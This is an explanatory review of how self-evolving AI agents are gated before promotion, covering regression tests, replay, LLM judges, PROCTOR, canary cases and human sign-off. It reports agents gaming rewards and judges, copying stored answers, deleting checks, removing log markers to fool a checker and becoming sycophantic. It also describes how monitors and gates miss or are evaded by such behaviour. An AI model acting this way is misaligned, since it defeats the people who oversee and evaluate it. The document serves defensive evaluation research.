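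Cai and colleagues also require new runs of both agents on every validation task, rather than reusing the incumbent's recorded results as its score. This removes the bias that comes from comparing new runs with a recorded one. Suppose an agent solves each of 100 tasks half the time, and in one recorded run it solves 50 and fails 50. An identical agent would solve about 25 of the failed tasks and fail about 25 of the solved ones, so a gate that compared it with the recording would count about 25 repairs and 25 regressions even though nothing had changed.

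They do not remove the noise, which raises D because random gains and losses both count as change. Two identical agents that each solve every task 90% of the time would each need nearly 300 runs per task before chance differences alone fell below a 2-point allowance. Cai and colleagues tested their gate on a benchmark of data-science coding problems, with an allowance of 50 points and a required contribution from failed tasks of 5. At those settings, the inequality guarantees an improvement only if the incumbent fails more than 90% of the time. Even so, the gate approved only 2 of 288 proposals, although about a third appeared to meet the target when the researchers reran them on other tasks. The rule usefully describes what a gate must establish, but there is little evidence yet that running it with a tight allowance is practical.

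The rule can also miss severe damage to a small group of customers. If the average change on retained tasks is at most 2 points, a group with 5% of those tasks could still lose up to 40 points, and one with 2% could fail completely. Cai and colleagues describe a stricter version that limits the average change across the worst-affected share of tasks. Setting that share at 5% protects every group at least that large, but can require up to about 20 times as much data.

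### Simpler rules against regressions

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple rule for accepting edits. It splits the tasks into a set whose failures the proposer may study and a held-out set. The gate accepts an edit if the number of passes rises on at least one set and falls on neither. An edit that gains ten passes on one set but loses one on the other is rejected, even though the total rises.

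With this gate, agents improved on both sets in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. The largest gain was from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, which tests work across several applications. But the gate used the same held-out tasks to choose the edits, so the held-out gains are likely somewhat too high.

The rule also compares totals within each set, so an edit that breaks five solved tasks can still pass if it fixes five others. When several edits pass separately, the algorithm merges them but doesn't test the combination until the start of the next round, when the combination is already the incumbent. Zhang and colleagues recommend stronger gates for higher-stakes changes.

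*HarnessX* applies a much stricter rule called the seesaw constraint: a candidate must not fail any task recorded as solved. A language model reviews and ranks the candidates, but it cannot override this check.

Noise makes such a rule very hard to satisfy. Suppose an agent succeeds on each of 80 solved tasks 98% of the time. An equally good agent has only a 20% chance of solving all 80 in one run, so a strict gate would usually reject it, along with many better candidates. Repeating the failed cases would show which regressions are real, but a team would also need to repeat some of the passed cases to catch regressions hidden by lucky passes.

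An edit may also help one kind of task and harm another. Instead of rejecting it, HarnessX can create a second version of the agent and send each task to the version with the better record on similar tasks. The regression check then covers only the tasks each version receives. The refund shop could use one prompt for damaged parcels and another for late returns. This keeps the edit's benefit, but the safety of both versions then depends on sending each conversation to the right one.

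### How safety can decay while the task score looks good

A replay set of only ordinary tasks can miss a serious regression. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents whose safety deteriorated as they evolved. In one experiment, a system called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow for ordinary programming problems. The researchers then tested whether the workflow that performed best on those problems would refuse to write malicious code.

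After evolving, the agent refused 5.6% of the harmful requests, down from 36.3%, and produced harmful code for 83.1%, up from 54.4%. AFlow had chosen the evolved workflow for its programming score, so a gate based on that score would have promoted it.

The danger would not have been obvious from reading the workflow. It generated three answers and combined them through a step that selected the best, which is sensible for ordinary problems. For harmful requests, however, this step tended to select the most detailed answer. In one case, it selected code that communicated with an attacker's server over code that only printed a simulation. Adding an instruction to consider safety at that step raised refusals only to 13.1%.

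Memory caused a similar decline in a stronger agent. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent collect strategies from its attempts to fix real software bugs. These strategies lowered its refusal rate for malicious code from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions raised the rate only to 66.9%. The underlying model stayed the same in both experiments, so the changes in text and control code were enough to weaken its refusals.

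Their customer-service experiment closely resembles the refund shop. An agent stored its past interactions and their ratings, and the researchers checked its safety on ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with good ratings. This is one simulated run with few test queries, but it shows why an occasional audit may come too late, because a single new memory can change how the agent handles many later requests.

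Averages across repeated runs can also hide failures. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares many separate runs of self-evolving agents and finds that losses of existing abilities are concentrated in a few runs. The average improved even though some agents became much worse. A team that deploys one evolved agent therefore needs to replay past cases on that agent rather than rely on the method's average results.

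### What a replay set should contain

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, that records of success are not enough to justify promoting a change. One success is evidence that the change is useful in that situation, but making it a general rule applies it to situations in which nobody has tested it. They argue that a promotion is safe only if, among other conditions, the loop has kept the evidence against the change. A loop that discards counterexamples can retain rules whose safety depends on circumstances that no longer hold. They present this as a possible cause of gradual decline and do not claim that usefulness and safety always conflict.

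The counterexamples to the rule "customers rate refunds highly" are conversations in which the right answer was to refuse a refund. A shop that builds its replay set from highly rated conversations will leave out most of these, because customers who don't get a refund rarely give high ratings.

| Kind of case | Example from the refund shop | Regression it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Solved cases | A late return that the agent handled correctly | Loss of ordinary skill |
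| Past failures that the team has fixed | The parcel that arrived broken on day 40 | Return of an old fault |
| Correct refusals | A second refund request for the same order | Growing willingness to say yes |
| Safety probes | A request for another customer's address | Loss of a protection that normal traffic rarely tests |

Refuscases and probes need harmless counterparts, or an agent could pass by refusing everyone. For example, a customer asking about their own address should get an answer. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends regression checks on both hazardous and benign tasks before a persistent change takes effect. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes systems that already combine the two, including SHE, which keeps a safety update only after checking that the agent remains useful, and Membrane, which revises its safety memories after both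 successful attacks and unnecessary refusals.

Teams need to collect rare cases deliberately. If one conversation in a hundred involves fraud, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes regressions on rare but important tasks as part of the main unsolved problem in automated agent evolution, since improving average performance is already possible.

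However, adding many fraud cases makes the replay set less representative, and the Two-Gate guarantee requires tasks in their real proportions. The shop could solve this by keeping two sets: a random sample of recent conversations to estimate average performance, and a collection of important cases with a separate pass mark for each group. Each group would still need enough cases. If a candidate handles 30 out of 30 fraud attempts correctly, its true failure rate on fraud could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

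The expected answers also go out of date. If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, some refunds that used to be correct become mistakes. A candidate that follows the new policy would appear to regress on the old cases, so the gate would reject it and leave the outdated behavior in place. Someone has to correct or remove these cases before the next comparison.

### Why a recording cannot answer a new action

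Replay is straightforward for a system that gives a single answer, such as Dropbox's relevance judge, because the query and document stay the same whatever rating the model gives. It is harder for an agent that acts over several turns, because the agent's actions affect what it sees next and a recording contains only the responses to the incumbent's actions.

Suppose the incumbent asked a customer for a photograph of a damaged parcel, received one, and approved the refund, but the candidate asks for the order number first. The recording doesn't show how the customer would have replied to that. The evaluator could supply the photograph anyway, but then the conversation no longer makes sense, and if it counts the mismatch as a failure, it penalizes the candidate for being different.

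*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured this problem with agents that fix bugs in real software. The experiment stopped recorded runs at 30% or 70% of their length and rebuilt the software environment by rerunning the recorded commands. A different model then continued from that point in one copy, and the original model continued in another as a control.

When the model was changed early in a run, the next action differed from the recording in 74% to 77% of runs, compared with 6% to 35% in the controls. On average, only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps were still valid. Later changes caused less divergence because the new model started from work already done.

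Gonuguntla then had the evaluator predict the result of each switch using only the new model's recorded attempt at the same bug. It was right 97% to 100% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. It was wrong in all five cases where it predicted a success or one occurred. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of them.

Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and the two small models solved at most 3% of the bugs in their full runs. The experiment also replaced the model, which probably changes more actions than a typical prompt edit. But even the unchanged models often departed from their recordings, one in at least 90% of controls and the other in about half. The basic problem remains for prompt edits, because a recording is least informative when the candidate does something new, and those are the cases that distinguish it from the incumbent.

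Statisticians have methods for estimating a new agent's performance from an old agent's records. The simplest gives more weight to recordings whose actions the new agent would have been more likely to take than the old one. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* that these weights can grow exponentially with the length of the run. If the new agent is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten recorded actions, that recording gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If it is half as likely, the weight is 1/1,024. A few recordings can therefore determine almost the whole estimate. The method also gives no information about actions the old agent never took, and an agent that writes free text could take an unlimited number of these.

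### Simulators, recorded responses and shadow runs

A team can run the candidate in a simulator, replay recorded tool responses to it, or do a shadow run, in which the candidate receives live requests but its actions have no effect. These methods differ mainly in what happens when the candidate acts differently from the incumbent.

| Method | Response to a new action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
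| Simulator | The simulator produces one | The response may be unrealistic |
| Recorded tool responses | None, unless the recording contains the same call | The comparison often stops early |
| Shadow run | None from the customer | The conversation continues along the incumbent's path |

All three let a team find problems before the candidate can do lasting harm. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that a rollback restores an agent's configuration but cannot reverse its actions in the outside world. Returning to the old refund prompt would not recover money already paid out under the new one.

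A simulator is the best choice when the team can reproduce the real environment. In Gonuguntla's experiment, the rebuilt software returned the recorded result code for 99.99% of about 11,700 repeated commands. The refund shop could give the candidate a copy of its order database and a payment tool that moves no money. The customer is harder to copy, because a language model playing that part may be more patient or truthful than real customers, and the candidate could learn to handle simulated customers better than real ones.

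A simulator's mistakes also build up over a conversation. If each simulated reply has a 95% chance of being realistic, independently of the others, a ten-turn conversation has only a 60% chance of being realistic throughout. Liu, Xiong and colleagues try to reduce this problem by training a simulator on recordings and adjusting it to the agent under test. They report that it ranks agents accurately on several benchmarks. Correct rankings help in choosing among candidates, but a gate that must detect a 2-point loss also needs accurate scores.

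Recorded tool responses are cheaper and exactly repeatable. They work well when the candidate looks up the same order and differs only in how it explains the decision. When the candidate makes a call that isn't in the recording, the evaluator should mark the case as undecided. Counting such cases as failures would favor the incumbent, and dropping them would leave mainly cases where the two versions behave alike. If a high share of cases are undecided, the team probably needs a simulator.

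A shadow run uses current requests, so it can expose problems that old recordings lack, such as a new product with unusual return terms. The team must block every tool that changes something, including payments and emails. The customer sees and answers only the incumbent's messages, so the comparison is reliable only until the candidate would first have acted differently. The shop can save the conversation at that point and continue it with both versions in the simulator.

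## The case for fixed checks that outrank the judge

Held-out scoring, statistical tests and replay all need an evaluator that can tell whether a case went well. A test suite can do this for code, but for work such as contract review, many teams rely on a language-model judge. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that such a judge should only advise. In Wahi's system, PROCTOR, the judge cannot override mechanical rules that block a change. Ordinary code can apply these rules the same way every time; an example is a limit on how many examples an edit may add.

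Wahi developed PROCTOR over several months of running prompt-optimization loops in production. Nine of the ten test suites covered contracts and legal compliance, and the tenth covered code quality.

### Four failures in production loops

In an early prototype, a judge rated codebases from 1 to 5, and a loop rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. One candidate replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose with no ratings, and the code that extracts ratings from its output filled in a 3 for each missing one. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the loop promoted the candidate, and only a human audit caught the problem.

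A judge that rates every codebase 3 can be more accurate than one that reads the code but rates it too generously. If the right ratings for four codebases are 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the generous judge gives 4, 4, 5 and 5, it is off by 1.5 points on average, while always answering 3 is off by only 0.5. Dropbox's evaluator closes this loophole by counting unreadable output as fully wrong.

In the compliance suites, agents had to explain why a clause broke the rules, and a judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge gave too much weight to certain key terms. The loop exploited this without any hint, rewriting the prompt so that every explanation began with a stock preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

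Another failure began with a wrong label. The software that turned reviewers' comments into labels looked for a particular string and marked the clause as compliant if the string was missing. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses but was labeled compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and counted the report as a false alarm, so the loop deleted the tax rules from the prompt. The score improved because the agent had stopped checking for tax clauses, which was part of its job.

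Some agents could also read stored results from earlier evaluations, and they copied the expected answers. On a suite of 47 contract cases, one skill's score fell from a reported 100% to 68.1% after Wahi removed the stored results and the agent's access to files. Across six suites, the affected runs all scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

Wahi came across these failures while pursuing other goals, so they show what can happen but not how often.

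### How reliable judges are as gates

Judges agree with people often enough to be useful. In *EvoSpatial* (2026), which evolves skills and tools for spatial reasoning, a judge matched human verdicts on 85.3% of audited records and accepted 8.0% of unsupported ones. Random errors at that rate would matter less than consistent ones, because a loop can exploit consistent errors. Wahi's code judge was consistently too generous. It gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained real passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive.

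A judge can also rank agents well overall and still be unreliable for promotion. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested a common kind of gate in which a simulated customer talks to each agent and a judge scores the conversations. The judge's ranking of 25 agents had a correlation of 0.94 with a ranking based mainly on whether each agent had left the database in the right state. But when two agents' success rates were within 10 points of each other, the judge preferred the worse agent in 31% of pairs, compared with under 1% of pairs that were far apart. The 31% is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 50%, but errors on close pairs matter for promotion because a candidate that differs from the incumbent by a few edits will usually have a similar success rate.

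Their results on customer satisfaction apply directly to the refund shop. Three people rated 150 conversations without knowing whether the agent had succeeded. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations they found satisfying, almost the same as its 57.3% failure rate across the whole sample. A judge that perfectly predicted satisfaction would therefore have been no help in predicting success. A judge given the agent's tool calls and the customer's goal did better. It was tested on a larger set in which 40.2% of conversations had failed, and 20.0% of the ones it accepted were failures.

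A judge's score can depend heavily on the evidence it is given. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a plausible answer that two leading models scored at 0.85 or higher, even though the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on. A fixed check of what the agent had searched and fetched gave the answer 0.

A judge's error rate can also change as the agent improves. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared three judges' verdicts with software test results for 35 versions of a coding agent. Given the same task and the same test result, the judges accepted more failed patches from stronger agents. A later check on eight versions of another agent found the same pattern. An evolution loop that improves the agent may therefore make its judge less reliable.

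Suppose two versions of an agent both succeed on half their tasks. The judge accepts 90% of successes from either version, but it accepts 30% of the old version's failures and 40% of the new version's. The new version then scores 65% and the old one 60%, a 5-point gain with no change in the true success rate.

Correcting the judge's scores with error rates measured on the old version makes this worse. The standard correction subtracts the 30% false-acceptance rate and divides by 0.6, the difference between 90% and 30%. It gives the correct 50% for the old version but 58.3% for the new one, so the false gain grows to 8.3 points. In Li's coding data, a similar correction raised the average comparison error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase may be sampling noise, which the division also magnifies.

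Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, put judges in control of a loop that evolves skill documents. They argue that a judge without an answer key must in effect solve each question to grade it. Let c be the chance that the judge solves a question with k possible answers. In their model, the chance that it scores a right answer above a wrong one, with ties counted as half, is at most:

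1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

When the judge guesses, c = 1/k and this upper limit is 1/2, the same as a coin toss. On research mathematics questions with five options, the judge solved 26.7%, which gives an upper limit of 0.54. The measured value was 0.49.

Judges that could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones had false-accept rates of 33% on factual questions and 50% on mathematics. A judge that could tell them apart on factual questions accepted no harmful changes, but its false-reject rate was 44%. The resulting skill scored 0.825, compared with 0.875 for a gate that decided at random and 0.908 for one that used the true answers. These differences are rough, with only two or three runs per setting, but they suggest that a competent judge is better at rejecting harmful changes than at recognizing helpful ones. The model doesn't apply when the judge has outside evidence or when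 checking an answer is easier than producing one.

### Six rounds of judge repair

The obvious response to a bad judge is to improve its instructions. Wahi tried this for six rounds with the code-quality judge.

| Round | Change | Exact matches, of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original instructions | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
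| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for unclosed subscriptions | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Only the last change helped much, and it didn't alter the scoring guide. The judge had been writing its score first, so the rationale that followed defended a number already chosen. Asking for the rationale first let the score depend on the reasoning. Wahi concludes that removing a choice from a model works better than instructing it to choose well.

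The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Round 6 gained five codebases over round 5 but only three over the original instructions. Even if the new order fixed five ratings and broke none, the one-sided p-value against round 5 would be 0.03. If it fixed seven and broke two, the p-value would be 0.09. Engineers rated only 15 of the 54 codebases, and a model calibrated against their ratings rated the rest, so the table mostly measures agreement with another model.

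A repaired judge can overfit too. Wahi's team had tuned the judge on those 15 codebases, where it reached 80% agreement, or 12 matches. If the judge still matched on those 12 in the full test, it matched on only 16 of the other 39 codebases, or 41%.

A loop can improve a judge's instructions if it has true outcomes to learn from. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) used GEPA to evolve a judge's scoring guide against recorded results from a customer-service benchmark. The share of failed attempts that the judge passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%. That is a drop of about a third, but a difference of only three attempts, and overall agreement with the true results did not improve significantly. The result weakens the claim that rewriting a judge's instructions never works, but the method needs true outcomes, which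 teams often lack when they turn to a judge.

### Separate roles for proposing, judging and applying

Wahi instead proposes limiting what any one part of the loop can do. If a single agent can read its surroundings, propose a change, approve it and apply it, one bad decision is enough to corrupt the system. PROCTOR divides this work among four roles.

| Role | Task | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Diagnose why training cases failed | Cannot propose prompt text |
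| Optimizer | Draft an edit from the diagnosis | Cannot run tests or apply the edit |
| Teacher | Grade the text of the edit | Cannot write or apply edits |
| Orchestrator | Run tests, apply edits and keep records | Can apply only edits that pass the fixed checks and the Teacher |

The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher are language models without tools. Their only input is what the Orchestrator sends them, and they keep no memory between iterations. The software enforces these limits, so they hold even if a model doesn't follow instructions. The Orchestrator remains a weak point because it both measures an edit's effect and applies the edit.

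Tests run in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which Wahi removed stored results and file access. This stopped agents from looking up the answers but also disrupted some that weren't cheating. One prompt told its agent to read a reference file before doing anything else, and four cases timed out as the agent kept trying to read it. Adding an exception below that instruction fixed two of the cases. Moving the exception to the top and stating that it took priority fixed all four.

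Before the Teacher sees an edit, the Orchestrator applies four fixed checks:

- The edit adds no more than one example.
- It changes no more than two instructions, or five if the Critic has called for a restructuring.
- It does not tell the agent to read files, search, run commands or call outside services.
- After a trial application, the prompt still parses and its declared output format is unchanged.

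The limit on examples is the tightest because an example can copy an answer from a training case into the prompt. The format check exists because an edit asked for a list where the scoring code expected another structure. The agent's answers were correct, but the scoring code crashed on them.

PROCTOR also fixes each suite's split between training and held-out cases for the whole run. The models that propose and grade edits never receive the held-out cases, and the Orchestrator reads only the overall pass rate. The held-out set usually has just four to eight cases, and suites with fewer than 20 cases have none. In the largest suite, one optimization run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi treats this as evidence of general improvement, but the held-out gain is only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the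 result by one case.

The fixed checks cost almost nothing. In that run, the models that diagnosed, drafted and graded the edit used about 15,000 tokens, the units of text that models process, while the tests used about 45 million. Running the fixed checks before the tests saves money whenever one rejects an edit.

### The acceptance rule and thirteen rejections

Let M be 1 if an edit passes every fixed check and 0 otherwise, let T be 1 if the Teacher approves it and 0 otherwise, and let P be the pass rate on the training cases. With c as the current prompt and c′ as the edited one, PROCTOR's rule is:

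apply c′ only if M = 1 and T = 1

keep c′ only if P(c′) ≥ P(c)

The Teacher can veto an edit but cannot override a fixed check. An edit that passes both must still do at least as well as the current prompt when the Orchestrator reruns the training cases. If it does worse, the loop tries to repair it, and restores the old prompt if that fails.

The last condition is looser than the greedy rule, because it accepts ties. It also uses cases whose failures the Critic has read, and a poor held-out result only raises a warning. PROCTOR therefore gives little protection against candidates that pass by luck.

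The rule also leaves the judge with more power than Wahi's slogan, "from oracle to advisor", suggests. In the contract suites with free-form answers, a language-model judge decides whether each case passes, so its verdicts determine P. The stock preamble full of favored terms was a permitted edit that could have passed all four fixed checks and raised the pass rate. Deleting the tax rules could have done the same, because the labels were wrong. Fixed checks work much better against the other two incidents, in which a prompt lost its scoring guide and agents could reach stored answers.

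Over about fifty iterations, Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversals.

| Reason | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lower pass rate after the edit | 6 | A suite fell from 88.9% to 33.3% |
| Instruction to use forbidden tools | 3 | The edit told the agent to read files or run commands |
| Too many examples | 2 | The edit exceeded the limit |
| Placeholder in place of content | 1 | The gutted scoring guide |
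| Canary case passed | 1 | An agent copied a stored answer |

The six reversals are good evidence against relying on the Teacher alone, since it had approved all six edits. But rerunning the tests caught these edits, and the greedy rule would have too. The two edits with too many examples may have been harmless. The models' written instructions allowed three examples per edit while the check allowed only one, so an Optimizer could follow its instructions and still fail the check.

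The placeholder entry is harder to count as a success because, by Wahi's account, the loop promoted that prompt and a person caught it. Rules that inspect an edit before it runs therefore succeeded most clearly against the three attempts to add forbidden tool instructions.

Wahi says three kinds of failure have no mechanical remedy. In one, the judge ranks a trivial defect above a serious one. For example, one judge failed an agent for reporting an illegal three-year contract term instead of a stray semicolon in the same clause. In another, the judge rejects a sound explanation because it uses different words.

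The account comes from one author, and all the models belong to one family. Most suites have fewer than 20 cases, each pass rate comes from a single run, and outsiders can't inspect the system. Wahi also doesn't compare PROCTOR with a loop that lacks its checks, so the report supports the individual lessons better than it supports the architecture.

### Canary cases

A canary case is a planted test that no honest agent can pass. Wahi discovered its value by accident, through a contract case whose expected answer was that a single period in a standard preamble was a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract supports that answer, so when agents began scoring 100%, they had to be getting answers from somewhere other than the contracts.

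PROCTOR now includes such cases on purpose. A perfect score triggers an investigation that blocks promotion until it is complete. The refund shop could add a conversation whose recorded outcome is a $41.37 refund that nothing in the conversation or the policy explains. An agent that produced that figure would almost certainly have seen the answer.

A canary can reveal a leak that nobody has thought of, while a scan for forbidden instructions catches only the wordings on its list. One canary is enough to catch an agent that copies every answer. If the agent copies each answer with probability f, independently of the others, m canaries will catch it with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. At f = 20%, one canary catches the agent 20% of the time and ten catch it 89% of the time. An agent that recognized the canaries and deliberately failed them would escape detection.

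Canaries do not detect an agent that only pleases the judge, because such an agent has no reason to produce the impossible answer. Their placement also matters, because a proposer that can read a canary and its expected answer may write the answer into the prompt as a lesson. The alarm would still reveal memorization, but investigators might waste time looking for a leak in the sandbox.

### A language model as the gatekeeper

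*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) relies on a model for more of the gate. The system evolves an agent's prompts, skills, tools and code, and a separate gate agent checks each change for two shortcuts. The gate agent scores how much the change copies failed training questions and their answers into the agent's files, on a scale from 0 to 1, and rejects changes that score above 0.8. It also rejects any change that adds more than five examples to a file. The optimizer receives the reason for a rejection and can revise the change up to three times.

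A change that passes must then do at least as well as the current agent on a batch of 40 training tasks. It may lose no more than 2.5 points (one task) on either of the two previous batches. After each pass through the training set, the accepted version that does best on a validation set is selected.

The full system scored 86.9% on questions about cloud telecom networks, compared with 80.1% without the gate agent's inspection. This is evidence that screening for shortcuts helps, and Wahi offers no comparable experiment. But the experiment removed both the limit on examples and the model's check for copied answers, so it doesn't show how much the model's check contributed. It also covers only one benchmark and one underlying model, and the scores have no error ranges.

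The two designs are more alike than the arguments for them suggest. In both, a model can reject a change after reading it, and measured performance decides whether an approved change stays. HarnessEvolve compares results with known answers, so its gate agent doesn't have to judge whether the evolved agent did the task well. Wahi also leaves the check for copied wording to a model, the Teacher, which looks for runs of about ten or more words taken from a training case.

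The gate needs a model here because the same sentence can be a sound rule or a memorized answer. Suppose an edit tells the refund agent to send claims above $200 to a manager. The rule is correct for future customers if the shop's policy sets that limit, but it may be worthless if the optimizer chose $200 because three failed training cases happened to exceed it. A mechanical ban on specific numbers would reject the edit in both cases. A reviewer has to know where the number came from, and a gate agent that sees the policy has a reasonable chance of working that out.

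Isolation prevents the optimizer from approving its own work, but the gate's errors can still depend on what the optimizer does. Suppose a gate agent wrongly passes a bad change 10% of the time, and its errors are independent from one attempt to the next. A first attempt and three revisions give that change a 34% chance of getting through, even if the optimizer learns nothing from the rejections. It will usually learn something, because each rejection comes with an explanation. Wahi acknowledges the same weakness in PROCTOR, where an edit that passes on the third attempt may be better or may just be tailored to the Teacher.

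A fixed rule returns the same result for the same edit every time, so resubmitting an unchanged edit gains nothing. But an optimizer can learn to rephrase an edit until the rule no longer matches it. It therefore makes sense to use rules for properties that code can measure exactly, such as format and length, to use a model to judge meaning, and to require every edit to pass both.

### Keeping the evaluator out of the candidate's reach

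None of these checks work if a candidate can edit them, so the evaluator and the gate need something like the Statistical Gödel Machine's protected layer. Two agents' scores are also comparable only if they come from the same evaluator.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* uses file permissions to restrict the agent that writes changes to its own workspace. The verifier, run records, logging tool and model settings are read-only. These limits stop the agent from disabling the verifier, switching to a stronger model or giving itself more computation. A stronger model might solve more tasks, but the gain would come from the model, not the edit under test.

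Each edit must also come with a prediction of which tasks it will fix and which it might break. In the next round, the loop compares the prediction with the results and confirms or reverts the edit. A persuasive explanation alone therefore can't keep an edit in place.

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) separates the evaluator from the agents even more clearly. The agents may rewrite their own workflow and tools for proving theorems, but a fixed program outside the search rechecks every proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. The agents' reports about themselves don't affect the verdict. Few business tasks have a checker this strong, but a shop can similarly check its payment database instead of trusting an agent's claim that it issued a refund.

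A candidate can defeat read-only scoring code if it supplies the evidence that the code reads. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114, for example, defeated its checker by removing log markers that its own code produced. The logs therefore need to come from a protected part of the system too. For the refund shop, this part would include the test conversations and expected outcomes, the parser and its default values, the judge's instructions, the tool logs, and the gate's thresholds and record of past attempts.

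Evaluators still need repairs, as the wrong tax label and the parser's default score show. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing changes to the evaluator on a separate suite and comparing each candidate with a frozen copy of its parent under the same random seeds and computing budget. The shop could test a revised judge on conversations whose outcomes staff had confirmed, while leaving the refund agent unchanged. It would then need to rescore the incumbent with the new judge, because scores from different judges are not comparable.

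Some systems evolve the evaluator as well as the agent. *VeriEvolve* (2026) generates checks for agents that use tools and revises them when agents produce misleading results, but it uses the benchmark's own verifier to decide which checks to admit. It also describes a related system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which keeps its evaluator fixed for a period and replaces it only after testing the new one against held-out true answers. Both systems can improve their evaluators, but they judge each change against a standard that the loop cannot rewrite.

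## The case for human reading and sign-off

Fixed checks block only the faults that someone thought to write a rule for. A person who reads the changed text can also notice faults that nobody expected, as when a human audit found that Wahi's judge prompt had no scoring guide. People can read these changes because the loops don't change the model's weights. If a loop made a company's refund agent promise refunds, the instruction would probably appear as a sentence in the prompt, whereas training would store the same habit in billions of numbers that no reviewer could interpret. Supporters of sign-off therefore want a person to read every evolved version before it goes live.

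They assume that a loop that finds an exploit will write it down in a form people recognize. Biddulph and Carroll tested this assumption by giving GEPA deliberately faulty rewards.

### Three tasks with faulty rewards

In each task, the measured reward pays for behavior that the true reward penalizes.

- **Hinted MMLU** uses multiple-choice questions from a standard knowledge test. Half of them contain a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a line of metadata or a remark by the user. The measured reward pays for the hinted answer, and the true reward always pays for the correct one.
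- **Targeted Sycophancy** simulates users with delusional ideas, such as a belief that the same black car is watching them from every corner. Notes on past conversations show whether the user trusts AI advice blindly or checks it. The measured reward pays for agreeing with trusting users and for giving skeptical users a sensible reply. The true reward pays for a sensible reply to everyone.
- **Word Chain** asks for a chain of words in which each neighboring pair appears in a common phrase, followed by a critique of the answer. A language model grades the chain after reading the critique, so admitting a weak link can lower the score. The true reward depends equally on the quality of the chain, graded without the commentary, and on whether the critique is honest.

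Biddulph and Carroll optimized Qwen3-30B-A3B in two ways. GEPA evolved its system prompt, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 writing the revisions. Reinforcement learning changed its weights and needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many runs of the model as GEPA. With GEPA's highest-scoring prompts, the model exploited the rewards almost whenever it could.

| Task | Measured reward | True reward | Exploited when possible |
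|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU, hint in metadata | 0.89 | 0.39 | 98% |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word Chain | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

A reader would need no training to see what is wrong with these prompts. The Word Chain prompt instructs the model to call every link valid and never "express doubt about your own answer". The Targeted Sycophancy prompt divides users into believers and skeptics, and instructs the model never to debunk anything a believer says.

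### How often the text reveals the exploit

To measure this across many prompts, Biddulph and Carroll used GPT-5 as a monitor. It read the evolved prompt for GEPA, and for reinforcement learning it read the reasoning the model writes before its answer (its chain of thought). They measured the monitor's recall as the share of cases of reward exploitation in which the text stated the exploit.

Among models that often exploited the reward, recall was higher for GEPA's prompts than for the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning in all three tasks. The gap was widest in Word Chain, where recall was 0.93 for prompts from runs in which the optimizer was told to look for exploits, and 0.01 for the trained models' reasoning. These exploits are simple enough to carry out without reasoning, so a trained model can use them without mentioning them.

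It is also harder to tell whether a chain of thought states an exploit than whether a prompt does. One model wrote that the user had said the answer was A and that it needed to understand why, then answered A. When Claude Opus 5 was used as the monitor, its verdicts differed from GPT-5's on 18.0% of the chains of thought but only 4.2% of the prompts. The choice of monitor matters most in Targeted Sycophancy. For the trained models that exploited the reward most, Biddulph and Carroll estimate that using Claude Opus 5 would raise recall from 0.45 to about 0.75, which is still lower than the recall for prompts.

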